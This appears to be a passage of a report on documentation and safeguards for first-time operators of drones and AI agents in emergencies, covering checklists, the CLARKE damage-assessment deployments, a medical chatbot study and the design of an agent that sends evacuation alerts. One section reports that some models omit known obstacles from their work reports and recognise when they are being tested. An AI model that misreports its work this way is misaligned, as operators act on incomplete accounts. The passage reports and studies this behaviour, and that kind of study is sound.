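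The clinic trial suggests one reason a checklist may not help. Staff used an adrenaline auto-injector incorrectly in 76% of instances, and many teams struggled to push air into the patient's lungs with a bag and mask. A checklist can remind someone to give an injection but does little for a person who has never learned to use the injector. The operating-room teams already had the manual skills and mostly needed help remembering the steps. First-time operators are more like the clinic staff, so a card for them should require as few practised skills as possible.

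People also have to notice the checklist. *Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence* compared paper checklists with ones displayed in a headset, and placed the paper booklets where real operating rooms keep them, beside the anaesthesia machine and at a nurse's station. A defibrillator's spoken prompts avoid this problem because they start when someone switches it on. A robot's instruction card should at least be attached to its controller.

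### When no checklist fits

The Deepwater Horizon crew had written procedures and well-control training, but these did not fit the event well. At about 9:30 pm they noticed strange pressures and stopped the pumps. Their procedure for suspected oil and gas entering the well was to check for flow and close the well, but they treated the readings as an anomaly to investigate and spent about ten minutes on tests and discussion. By the time they acted, gas was already rising above the blowout preventer.

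A checklist only helps someone who recognises the situation it is for. The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 had a similar difficulty because their manuals did not mention the software that was pushing the nose down. A document for first-time operators therefore needs an instruction for when they don't know what is wrong. The National Commission's chief counsel argues that on the Deepwater Horizon rig, this instruction should have been to close the well first and investigate afterwards. For a drone, it might be to press pause.

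Once drilling mud burst onto the rig floor, the crew had at most six to nine minutes before the first explosion. They needed to send the flow overboard, away from the engines and other things that could ignite gas. Transocean's procedure for gas in the pipe above the blowout preventer didn't specifically recommend the overboard line until its ninth step. The crew sent the flow to a device that separates gas from mud, and the flow soon overwhelmed it. The chief counsel concedes that gas might have blown back over the rig anyway, because there was little wind, but thinks that sending the flow overboard would probably have given the crew more time.

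The order of steps that suits a slow, mild problem can be wrong for a fast one. The action that can't be delayed should come first, even if operators will rarely need it.

Even a good default can have effects that its author did not foresee. The CSB concluded that closing the pipe ram, which was the right action and briefly sealed the well, also created the pressure difference that buckled the pipe. It wrote that the industry had not recognised that this could happen after a crew closed a well in time. Rewording the procedure would not have helped, because the people who wrote it did not know about the danger.

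### Fact sheets for emergency medical devices

US law already requires a short document for some machines that staff may be using for the first time. In a declared emergency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a medical device that it has not approved for that use. It must then ensure, as far as is practicable, that health workers know the authorisation is only for emergency use, the device's significant known and potential benefits and risks, how much about these is still unknown, and the available alternatives. It must also ensure that patients know they may refuse the device. The FDA usually does this by requiring the manufacturer to supply one fact sheet for health workers and another for patients.

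In March 2020, expecting a shortage of ventilators for COVID-19 patients, the FDA issued an authorisation that could cover many models, including anaesthesia machines and breathing aids that manufacturers had modified to work as ventilators. An experienced intensive-care nurse might be unfamiliar only with the model, while a colleague moved from another ward might never have used a ventilator.

The fact sheets were suited to deciding whether to use a device, and they disclosed its uncertain status to the user. Someone responding to an alarm at the bedside would need the separate operating instructions. The requirement shows that a regulator can make short documents a condition of emergency use, but nobody appears to have measured whether staff read the ventilator fact sheets, or whether those who did made fewer mistakes.

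### A one-page card

A card for an AI or robotic system should cover what the system is for, where people have tested it, how it fails, how to stop it, what it does if the link drops, and whom to call. This example uses an invented search drone and invented figures.

| Kestrel search drone, unit 17 | Software 5.2. We checked this card against this drone on 2 November 2026. If the start screen shows another version, call before you fly. |
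|---|---|
| To stop it | Press the red button once and it hovers. Hold the button for 3 seconds and it lands straight below. Do not land it on people or water. If you don't know what it is doing, make it hover. |
| If the link drops | It hovers for 30 seconds, climbs to its return height and flies back to where it took off. Keep that spot clear. Return height today: ____ m, set by ________. |
| Whom to call | Duty pilot, day or night: radio channel 5. If nobody answers and you are unsure, land it and search without it. |
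| What it is for | Finding people on open ground by day. Never use it to decide that an area is empty. |
| Where we tested it | 240 flights over fields and beaches, May to September, in wind up to 10 m/s. We have not tested it at night, in smoke, or over forest or snow. |
| How it fails | In those tests it missed 1 person in 5. Of every 10 marks on the screen, 9 were not people, so check each picture yourself. It cannot detect wires. |

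The first three rows are for someone in trouble, and the others are for someone deciding whether to fly. The return height is blank because someone who knows both the drone and the site should set it before each deployment.

The warning about empty areas follows from the miss rate. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a missing person is in a certain field, and the drone flies over it without marking them. The chance that they are there is still

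(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

That may be low enough to search elsewhere first, but not to rule out the field. The operator can't do this calculation for a wood, because nobody has measured the miss rate there.

A card this short leaves out charging, maintenance and most faults, which belong in a manual. An expert might find it too crude, and a beginner could still run into a problem it doesn't cover. The duty pilot handles those problems by radio, so an agency that can't staff the radio channel should not hand out the drone with only a card.

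### System cards and European rules

AI developers already publish documents about their systems' limits, but few would help an operator in a hurry. Developers release a report called a system card with a new AI model, describing how they tested it, what it can do and what risks remain. System cards grew out of the short model cards that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. System cards now often run to more than a hundred pages, and their main readers are researchers, journalists and regulators.

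Besides being long, a system card usually describes a model as released, while an operator uses a product that combines the model with particular instructions, tools and permissions. Even an entirely accurate card may not describe what the product does when its connection fails. The drawings at the Macondo well had a similar limitation because they showed a stack that Transocean had since changed.

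A California law that took effect in January 2026 makes developers of the most advanced AI models publish basic facts with each new model, including its intended uses and a way to contact the company. They can do this in a system card, but the law does not require a page for operators.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer. For systems it classes as high-risk, Article 13 requires instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect its performance, the measures for human oversight, and how to contact the provider. These items make up most of the drone's card. But the Act sets no page limit, and a provider that tries to be complete may produce instructions too long to read in an emergency. The article covers changes the provider planned in advance, but it does not require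 a document about each unit.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. The listed uses include sorting emergency calls and dispatching ambulances or fire engines. Even then, Article 13 probably would not apply directly to the search drone, because the Act leaves most requirements for drones to EU aviation law.

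Separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Providers must give technical information to companies that build the models into their own products. Those companies can use the information to write better instructions, but the operator may never see it.

### Testing the document on newcomers

The person who wrote a card is a poor judge of whether it is clear, because they already know what it means. Testing the card means checking separately that it is correct for this machine and that a stranger can use it.

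For the first job, a technician should test every line of the instructions using the actual unit. They press the red button, time the landing and cut the link in flight over a safe area. At the Macondo well, the same test would have meant pumping fluid into the pipe ram's port and watching which ram closed before the stack went down.

The second job needs people who have never seen the machine but resemble its likely operators, such as volunteer firefighters rather than the manufacturer's engineers. The tester gives them the card and the drone, allows a minute for reading, then asks them to launch the drone and stop it without any other help. The tester records how long they take and what they press first. They should perform each action and not just explain it, for the reason illustrated by the clinic staff with the auto-injectors. Later rounds can add gloves, noise, poor light and an interruption.

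Some tasks should test judgement. A tester might ask people to search a smoky wood, which the card does not support, and see whether they object, or hand out a card for an older software version and see who notices. The most informative comparison would give all the newcomers the same brief demonstration and give the card to a randomly chosen half. A good card should make people quicker to stop the drone and more willing to use it over a field, but less willing to rely on it in smoke.

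A few readers are enough to find the worst wording. By the same arithmetic as for practice runs, five readers have an 83% chance of revealing a mistake that misleads 30% of people, but only a 41% chance of revealing one that misleads 10%. Raising the chance to 90% for the rarer mistake would take 22 readers. Proving that the card works takes more people than finding its faults. Even if 20 out of 20 newcomers stop the drone correctly, up to 14% of newcomers might still fail.

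It makes sense to test the card on five people, correct it and test it on five more, because the first group will probably have trouble with the same few sentences. The second group must be new, since anyone who has stopped the drone once no longer needs the card to find the button.

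## How responders used AI damage assessments after two hurricanes

In Florida in 2024, researchers at Texas A&M University ran AI damage assessment software and sent maps and tables to emergency managers, who had to decide how much to rely on them. The managers never operated the software themselves, whereas a card like the drone's is meant for the person at the controls.

The system, CLARKE, labels damage to buildings and roads in drone photographs. Robin Murphy leads the project. Drone teams at recent disasters had delivered 47 to 369 GB of images a day, more than people at the scene could send or examine. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes CLARKE's use after Hurricanes Debby and Helene as the first operational deployment of a system that assesses building damage in drone images. Similar models had assessed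 satellite images after a tornado and an earthquake in 2023, but one pixel of a satellite image covers 30 to 50 cm of ground, compared with 2 to 5 cm for a typical drone image.

### From the drone to the emergency manager

Florida's drone task force, FL-UAS1, flew one of the missions after Debby in August and two after Helene in September. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions* that the agencies in charge chose where to fly for their own purposes, and the researchers used whatever images suited the model.

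Mapping software stitched the photographs into one large image in which every pixel had a latitude and longitude. The researchers, working remotely, laid existing building outlines over it. The model assigned a damage class to each pixel inside an outline, then combined those classes into one label for the building, ranging from "no damage" to "destroyed". It also labelled roads as clear, partly affected or totally affected. The researchers checked every building label by hand before sending the labels on.

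The pilots were doing their usual work. The researchers knew the model but had not used it in a disaster before, and the emergency managers had not worked with its results before. Florida agencies received only informal training during the response. The researchers later gave formal training to 91 practitioners from 57 agencies, covering the limits of aerial images, which way the model tends to err, and how to plan flights for it. Of the 21 who completed a survey afterwards, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, 11 answered "maybe" and one answered "no". The 70 who did not complete the survey may have been less keen.

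Texas A&M held a second course, a two-hour online one, in September 2025. It required no knowledge of AI and ended with a written test. Participants learned to interpret the labels, request maps of routes around damaged roads, and tell drone teams how to fly. The university and the task force would still install and run the software.

### Eighteen minutes of computing and a day of waiting

The model labelled 222 buildings after Debby and 193 after Helene. The computation took 18 minutes for all 415 buildings, or less than three seconds each.

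In every case, the researchers waited about a day between hearing that a team had collected images and being able to run the model on them. Computing took 18 minutes for three maps, an average of six minutes each, or about 0.4% of the time from that first notice to a set of labels. A computer ten times faster would have saved about five minutes per map. Checking the results and getting them to someone who could use them took more time. Manzini and colleagues do not report when any manager acted on a label, so the full delay between flight and decision is unknown.

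In Texas A&M Stories' *Texas A&M disaster-response AI gains national recognition, expanded use among emergency responders* (2026), Thomas Manzini, one of CLARKE's developers, says the system produces assessments in minutes instead of 18 to 24 hours. That may be true once the images have arrived, but it does not describe what happened in 2024.

Responders also received fewer than 415 labels. The researchers withheld the results for Dekle Beach, one of the two places mapped after Helene, because they judged them invalid. The 193 buildings apparently include those in Dekle Beach, since the imagery given for them totals 7.025 GB, the combined size of both Helene maps.

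### Four difficulties

Poor connectivity caused the longest delays. Drone teams relied on satellite internet and a mobile network for emergency services, and other work took priority over sending images. After Helene, someone carried one map to the emergency managers by hand, so the researchers could not run the model on it until the drone teams had gone home. Pennsylvania's emergency agency also asked for help with flooding from the remains of Debby. A crewed aircraft had collected 456 GB of images there, and the researchers had to download them through a web browser.

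The slow connections also caused a problem with resolution. To get the Dekle Beach map out quickly, the team shrank it to 15 MB, with each pixel covering 25.3 cm of ground. The other Helene map, of the town of Mayo, had 1.65 cm pixels and took up 7 GB. The model had been trained on much sharper images than the shrunken map. When the researchers later ran the model on the full version of the Dekle Beach map, 82.6% of the buildings received a different label. Shrinking the file was sensible for a person who wanted a quick look, but it made the image useless as input to the model.

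The building outlines often did not line up with the photographs, so the model could label a patch of lawn instead of a building. At Dekle Beach, the researchers made 13 adjustments by hand to correct the outlines of 46 buildings. After the correction, 39.1% of the labels were different. In their deployment paper, they describe this as a performance loss of at least 39.1%, but it is only a rate of disagreement, since nobody checked which labels were right. On test images with known answers, misalignment lowered the model's score much less, from 0.554 to 0.524.

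After Debby, the researchers sent the damage assessments mainly as digital map layers, which people without mapping software could not easily read. The emergency operations centre had one mapping specialist, who was soon overwhelmed. For Helene, the researchers added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses, which anyone could open.

### How accurate the labels were

Nobody has published a study comparing the labels from Debby and Helene with ground inspections. The accuracy figures come from earlier disasters. *CRASAR-U-DROIDs* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2024) describes the images used to train and test the model, which show 21,716 buildings in ten disasters. The researchers trained the model on six of these disasters and tested it on the other four, which fairly approximates using it in a new disaster.

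They scored it with a measure called F1, which for any one class is

F1 = 2C / (2C + A + M)

where C is the number of correct detections, A the number of false alarms and M the number of misses. A perfect score is 1. Averaged over the five building classes, the model scored 0.554, while random guessing scored 0.175. The deployment paper does not give a separate score for each class of building damage, so it is unclear whether the model was better at recognising destroyed houses than slightly damaged ones.

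*A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) reports scores by class for roads and measures C, A and M in kilometres of road.

| Road label | F1 with road lines corrected | F1 with road lines uncorrected | F1 for random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.912 | 0.904 | 0.484 |
| Partly affected | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.107 |
| Totally affected | 0.263 | 0.191 | 0.074 |

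The model was good at recognising clear roads, which are by far the most common, but worse than random guessing at finding partly affected ones. Practitioners said they would have preferred labels that distinguish, for example, flooding from fallen trees, because these stop different vehicles. But when the researchers trained the same type of model on ten such labels, it scored zero on every label except "clear".

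### False alarms and missed blockages

After the deployments, practitioners told the researchers that they could tolerate false alarms on roads far better than misses. They immediately checked whether reported damage would stop their vehicles. The model marked most roads clear, so they largely ignored that label. They could therefore catch a false alarm before it did harm, but nobody would recheck a blocked road that the model had marked clear.

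Suppose, using invented figures, that a map covers 200 stretches of road, 20 of them blocked. Checking a reported blockage in the photographs takes 2 minutes. Each missed blockage delays a truck by 45 minutes, because the driver has to turn back. The researchers can set the model to report only blockages it rates as very likely, or to report doubtful ones too.

| | Likely blockages only | Doubtful ones too |
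|---|---|---|
| Blockages found | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| False alarms | 18 | 45 |
| Labels that are correct | 88% | 76.5% |
| Time spent checking reports | 64 minutes | 126 minutes |
| Time lost to missed blockages | 270 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Total time lost | 334 minutes | 216 minutes |

The second setting makes almost twice as many mistakes but saves the crews about two hours. F1 wrongly ranks the first setting higher, at 0.54 to 0.43, because it counts false alarms and misses equally. A developer who chose the model with the best F1 could easily give responders the worse one.

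The second setting is better only if someone has time to check 63 reports. If nobody does, a usable road may stay off the route map, and an ambulance may take a long, unnecessary detour. How crews understood "clear" also matters. A driver who took it to mean the road was open would be less prepared for a fallen tree than one who ignored the label. The researchers do not report which response was more common.

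Practitioners also accepted more errors when results came early, and they named no single level of accuracy that would always be good enough. Whether to rely on the AI map depends on how well crews would manage without it. In the example, they could wait until the next day for a flawless map made by people. If their trucks have run into half of the blockages by then, they have lost 450 minutes, more than they would with either setting of the model. But if the AI map also takes a day to arrive, it has no advantage over the flawless one. The 2024 results came too late to benefit much from practitioners' greater tolerance for errors in early results.

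In tabletop exercises, Florida emergency managers were even open to 50% accuracy if they could have the information within a day, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data*. That figure is hard to interpret, because if a tenth of roads were blocked, a program that marked every road clear would be 90% accurate without finding a single blockage. At the formal training, practitioners asked only one question about how the researchers had evaluated the model. They were more interested in whether its results would fit into their existing work. This may be reasonable for people who check every report of damage, but those checks won't catch damage the model failed to report.

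The evidence about how practitioners behaved comes from their conversations with Manzini and colleagues, who built the system and do not say how many practitioners they spoke to. Practitioners may have been polite, or may have remembered the reports they checked better than the roads they never looked at. No comparison group worked without the labels, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not yet measured CLARKE's impact, so it is unknown whether it led to faster or better decisions.

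### Use and testing since 2024

Magill (2025) reports in *Inside the Drone-Powered 'Magic Box' for Emergency Management* that the researchers have also used CLARKE to help search for a woman missing on a hiking trail in Japan. In such searches, the software picks out specks of colour that might be clothing, and a person decides whether they matter. Manzini told Magill that the system was still in "early beta" and that the team would want to be involved in any deployment.

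By November 2026, 125 responders from 63 agencies had trained on the system. But Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026) list only Debby and Helene as operational deployments in *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, published that October. They know of one other system that has assessed damage from drone images in a real disaster, the 2024 floods in Valencia, Spain.

Their paper describes a large exercise on 19 May 2026, for which 23 drone teams in Florida and Missouri trained to collect images for a central office. Seven of the teams produced nine maps for CLARKE. Computing took an average of 3.5 minutes per map, but uploading took about an hour, even though the networks were intact.

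The building model, by then a newer type, scored 0.834 on a version of F1 that here equals the share of buildings labelled correctly. Manzini and colleagues call this part of the system mature, but the score is weak support for that. Only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage, so a program that marked every building undamaged could have scored about 0.90. The researchers concede that an exercise without disaster damage is a poor test of the model. The model's lack of obvious trouble in Missouri is more encouraging, since it had done poorly in the mountains of Pennsylvania.

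The road model marked 35.3% of the road length as damaged, when the true figure was about 5%, so at most one in seven of the kilometres it marked was actually damaged. On one map it marked nearly 80% of the roads as totally damaged. Shadows, dark tar and misplaced road lines seem to have caused most of the errors. The researchers concluded that the road model was not ready for operational use. Responders who check every report can cope with some false alarms, but here they would have to check about a third of the road network.

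One of the researchers ran the model during the exercise. This researcher had no contact with the drone teams and usually none with the emergency managers, who could open the results from a shared folder without knowing about any problems. Manzini and colleagues therefore want someone skilled in machine learning to check all results before they go out, and warn that developers who skip this step might be legally liable for any resulting harm.

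They also want to run the model beside the drone team, which would remove the need for an upload. Manzini and Gottron report in *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* that CLARKE can now run on an ordinary laptop without a connection. But a drone team may have nobody qualified to check the labels. In that case, the agency would have to send an expert with the laptop, just as robot crews travel with their robots, or let a first-time operator decide which labels to send out.

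## AI assistants and agents in the hands of first-time operators

CLARKE produces a fixed set of labels, so a first-time operator can at least learn what each one means. An assistant built on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, takes requests in ordinary sentences and answers in ordinary sentences rather than from a fixed set of outputs. An AI agent also takes actions through software or machines, such as looking up a map, filling in a form or sending a message.

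The operator of an AI assistant has no controls to learn, which removes much of what the drivers at Fukushima and the trainees at KHG struggled with. But someone who finds a switch marked "arm" learns that the robot has an arm, while an empty text box gives no hint of what the program can do or which facts it needs. An agent that can only draft an evacuation alert may look exactly like one that can send it to every phone in the county. A drone pilot can often look up to see what the drone has done, but after an agent acts, its operator may have only the agent's own summary of what happened.

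### When members of the public consulted language models

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published by Bean, Payne and colleagues in February 2026, is a randomised study of how well untrained people judge a medical problem with a language model's help. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined themselves as the patient and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They also listed the medical conditions they had in mind, which the researchers compared with lists by four other doctors.

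Three groups each used a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Who judged the scenario | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
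| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| People using other methods | A little under half | No significant difference from people using the models |

People with a model named a relevant condition significantly less often than people without a model. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high, and the table's "a little under half" comes from this ratio.

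In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, partly because people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the first message in 16 of them contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

The larger loss came after a relevant condition had come up in conversation. In roughly half of these conversations, the participant's final answer did not include one. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants' choices among them were only slightly more accurate, with 39% of the conditions in their final answers correct.

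Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice substantially. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. The model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These results describe models from 2024. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to current assistants. But the 2024 models already knew enough to name a relevant condition 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge could not have raised that figure much. Users needed a model that asked for the missing symptom and gave one clear recommendation. A newer model may well do this better, and an agency can test this with its own staff.

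Bean and colleagues also tried two kinds of test that needed no human participants, and neither predicted how people would do. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to their results with participants. When another language model played the patient, the scores were too high and only weakly related to those of real people. A vendor's benchmark results are therefore weak evidence of how an emergency office would do with the product.

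The participants were new to the medical problem, though not necessarily to chatbots, and they faced no danger or deadline. An exhausted official would have less attention for describing the situation fully. Unlike most patients, however, a dispatcher knows which facts matter in an emergency call. The models in this study only gave advice, which participants could ignore. They would not have had that chance if an agent had acted on their incomplete first messages.

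### Obstacles the agent does not mention

In November 2026, OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. They scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces this finding from OpenAI's safety overview. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which gives a missing file as an example of such an obstacle, reports that the omissions became more common in two tests and that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception".

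An incomplete answer that looks complete can mislead a first-time operator, whether or not "deception" is a fair word for it. Suppose an official asks an agent for every care home in an evacuation zone. The county lists large homes in one file and small ones in another, and the agent can't open the second. It returns a neat table of 22 homes. Someone who has worked in the county's health department for years would know that there are about 30 and ask where the rest are. A newcomer assumes the list is complete and sends buses only to those 22 homes.

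An agent may also stop too soon. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers complained of premature task completion, unproductive loops and confusing responses. OpenAI thinks some reviewers missed last-minute improvements, but accepts that the experience could be better. The complaints don't show how often an agent stops early, but they came from people who review such models and knew what a finished job should look like.

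Developers' tests may also understate the problem. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time. A county could copy the Codex approach by instructing its agent to list every obstacle. But OpenAI says only that this reduces the problem, so the county would also need a record that the agent does not write.

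### Agents that leave the checking to each other

A product with one chat window may run several agents behind it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied whether a team of agents handles safety as well as a single agent running on the same model in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

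No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. A program that kept to the budget would miss at least half of the cases, so the agents had to decide which goal to prioritize.

In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others one agent acted as project manager and divided the work among eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 5 points and 1 point for the remaining two.

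Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. They had another language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. When the researchers controlled for the three behaviours, the average advantage of a single agent fell from 24 points to 4.

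Each programmer agent understandably kept to its assigned module. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrites other people's work without permission causes other problems.

The reliable remedy was to name one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the project manager write a document setting out what the finished system had to do to be safe. Without the document, naming a safety lead worked on three models but gave uneven results on the other two. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. Having agents review each other's work made little difference, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

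The remedies ranked similarly on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the combination only partly helped one of the other models. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the gap less well. An agency therefore can't infer how a team of agents will behave from tests of one agent, or from the same team's performance on another task.

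The experiments involved no human operator and no emergency. They used only Anthropic's Claude models, and two of the researchers work at Anthropic. The sepsis task had two stated goals, catching patients and saving money, and "safety" there means favouring the first. A team that missed more patients did save money, as its instructions had asked.

Even so, the result matters to anyone who buys such a product. In a system for sending alerts, one agent might choose the zones, another write the message, and a third translate it. Each could do its part correctly without any agent comparing the finished alert with the fire captain's request. A first-time operator will probably assume that the system has checked this. The buyer should ask the vendor which agent does the check and whether it can stop the alert.

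### Which tools are in use

Texas A&M's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026) announces a system that filters and sorts disaster, weather and humanitarian reports so that emergency staff can find what they need. The system chooses what staff see and leaves the action to them, though announcements like this are easily mistaken for evidence that agents already do the work of emergency offices. The system's most serious error would again be an omission, because staff are unlikely to notice that a report is missing if the system filtered it out or ranked it low.

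Purchases tend to be more conservative. *As disaster costs rise, tech firms target emergency response* (Daftari, 2026) describes how the US Federal Emergency Management Agency considered rebuilding parts of its crisis management system, which it estimated would take two to three years and cost $16 million to $25 million. The agency instead chose a cloud-based service from Juvare, an established supplier of emergency software. Daftari adds that procurement can be slow, and that integration, security and training raise the cost of a new product. This is a real adoption decision, but it does not show an AI agent acting on its own in a disaster.

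Emergency alerts are an attractive use for AI assistants because people write them badly under pressure. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) suggests that chatbots could help with disaster communication if the public takes them seriously. Letting an AI draft a message is also much less risky than letting it send one, as long as a person reads the draft. To tell whether an agent has really been deployed for alerts, one would want to know which agency used it, in which emergency, and what it could do without a person's approval.

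### An agent that sends evacuation alerts

Suppose a county gives an AI agent that sends emergency alerts to an employee from its planning department. The employee knows the county well but has never sent an alert and has had only an hour's training on the agent. A fire captain radios that everyone east of Mill Road must leave. The employee passes this on to the agent, which locates the fire, chooses the zones, looks up closed roads, picks a route out, writes the message, translates it into Spanish, selects the channels and sends the alert.

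The county could let the agent do all this automatically, make the employee confirm every step, or require confirmation only for the last one. The comparison below rests on these invented figures:

- The agent needs 1 minute for all eight steps.
- In 10% of alerts, it gets the area or the instructions seriously wrong.
- Confirming one of the first seven steps takes 30 seconds, and confirming the finished alert takes 1 minute.
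- An employee who checks only the finished alert catches 80% of the serious errors, and one who checks every step catches 90%.
- Correcting an error takes 3 minutes before the alert goes out. Afterwards it takes 20 minutes, about as long as Los Angeles County needed to send its corrected message.

If c is the share of errors that the employee catches, the average time until the people in danger receive a correct alert is

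time with no errors + 0.10 × (3c + 20(1 − c))

| What the employee confirms | Time with no errors | Wrong alerts sent, per 100 | Average time to a correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 minute | 10 | 3.0 minutes |
| Every step | 5.5 minutes | 1 | 6.0 minutes |
| Only the sending | 2 minutes | 2 | 2.6 minutes |

Confirming each step prevents one more wrong alert in 100 than confirming only the last step, but it more than doubles the average wait. The reduction in wrong alerts also depends on the employee reading all eight screens. If the employee starts clicking through and catches only 60% of errors, the county sends four wrong alerts in 100, twice as many as with a single confirmation.

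A single confirmation is enough here because the first seven steps change nothing outside the office and the finished alert shows all their results. In other jobs, the early steps can have outside effects. If the agent sends a bus to the wrong school, the county could call it back, but the road may have closed by then. For this purpose, an action counts as irreversible if reversing it would take longer than the people affected have.

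The 80% figure also assumes that the employee can see the error, but the staff in Los Angeles could not. The confirmation screen should therefore show the area that the alert gateway received. The county should set the gateway itself to block the alert until the employee confirms it, so that the safeguard does not depend on the agent following its instructions.

### How the agent should behave

The confirmation screen should restate the goal and the area affected in terms that the employee can check:

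> This tells people in zones 12 and 13, east of Mill Road, to leave now by Route 9. It will reach about 4,200 phones. Zone 14 is not included.

The employee may know nothing about the agent but does know that Mill Road has a few thousand residents, so they would notice if the summary gave the number as 9,800,000. Reading the summary takes up part of the minute for confirming the alert, and a fluent summary may reassure the employee even when it is wrong, much as a robot's explanation persuaded people to follow it to an exit that was no closer. The summary is useful only if the agent generates it from the settings about to take effect, because a rephrased request would match the original even if the settings were wrong.

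Before acting, the agent should ask a question if the answer is likely enough to change what it does. Let q be the chance that the answer changes the area, and t the time it takes to ask and answer. With the figures above, an error in the area costs an average of 6.4 minutes even with a final check, so asking is worthwhile when

q × 6.4 > t

If a wrong guess would lose about 6.3 minutes and a question takes half a minute, the agent should ask only when its chance of guessing wrong is more than about 8%. Suppose the county has two Mill Roads, and there is a 30% chance that the captain meant the one farther from the fire's last reported position. Asking which one he or she meant takes half a minute and saves 1.9 minutes on average. Asking whether to write "wildfire" or "brush fire" saves no time. Five questions at once would take two and a half minutes and would probably get careless answers,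 so the agent should ask the one that matters most and prepare both versions of the alert while it waits.

More than half of the conversations that Bean and colleagues read began with incomplete information, which supports having the agent ask questions. The conversations also suggest that the agent can't expect the operator to know which facts are missing. A question like "Which Mill Road, Eastfield or Harlow?" tells a novice exactly what the agent needs, whereas "Is there anything else I should know?" leaves the novice to work that out.

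When the agent finishes, it should report what it has not done as well as what it has. The report might mention that the Spanish message failed to send, or that the list of care homes came from only one of two files. These details can clutter the report, so the agent should put first anything that leaves people without a warning or with a wrong one. Because agents sometimes leave out obstacles, ordinary software should also compare the request with the records, which requires no judgement and should not involve a language model. This check would show, for example, that the operator requested alerts for three zones but the gateway confirmed only two.

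Deciding what the agent should do outside its tested uses is harder. Suppose the county has tested it only on wildfires, and now a tanker is leaking chlorine. Refusing to help may be the worst response. Without the agent, the employee might take 15 minutes to prepare an alert and choose the wrong area one time in five. If a wrong choice adds 20 minutes, the average is 19 minutes (15 + 0.2 × 20). If the agent prepares the alert in 2 minutes, the average would be 12 minutes (2 + 0.5 × 20), even if it chose the wrong area half the time and the employee never noticed.

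But those averages count only delay, and a wrong alert could send people into the gas. It would be better for the agent to do the familiar parts of the job and leave the untested part to a hazardous-materials officer. The agent can write the message, find the contact numbers and display the wind direction, while the officer chooses the area by phone. The agent would need a list of its tested uses that software can check, like the corresponding lines on the drone's one-page card. This arrangement adds the few minutes it takes to reach the officer, and it fails if nobody answers.

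Lastly, the agent should be able to hand over the work with a short account, whether it has reached its limit or the employee's shift is ending:

> The order to leave reached phones in zones 12 and 13 at 4:12 pm. The Spanish version has not gone out. Zone 14 has had no alert, and the fire is 3 km away. Someone needs to decide about zone 14 by 4:25 pm.

A short summary from the agent lets a newcomer act without reading the earlier conversation, but whatever the agent leaves out will probably stay missing for the rest of the emergency response. The full record should be one click away, and the deadline for a decision should leave the newcomer time to understand the situation.

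### The case against caution

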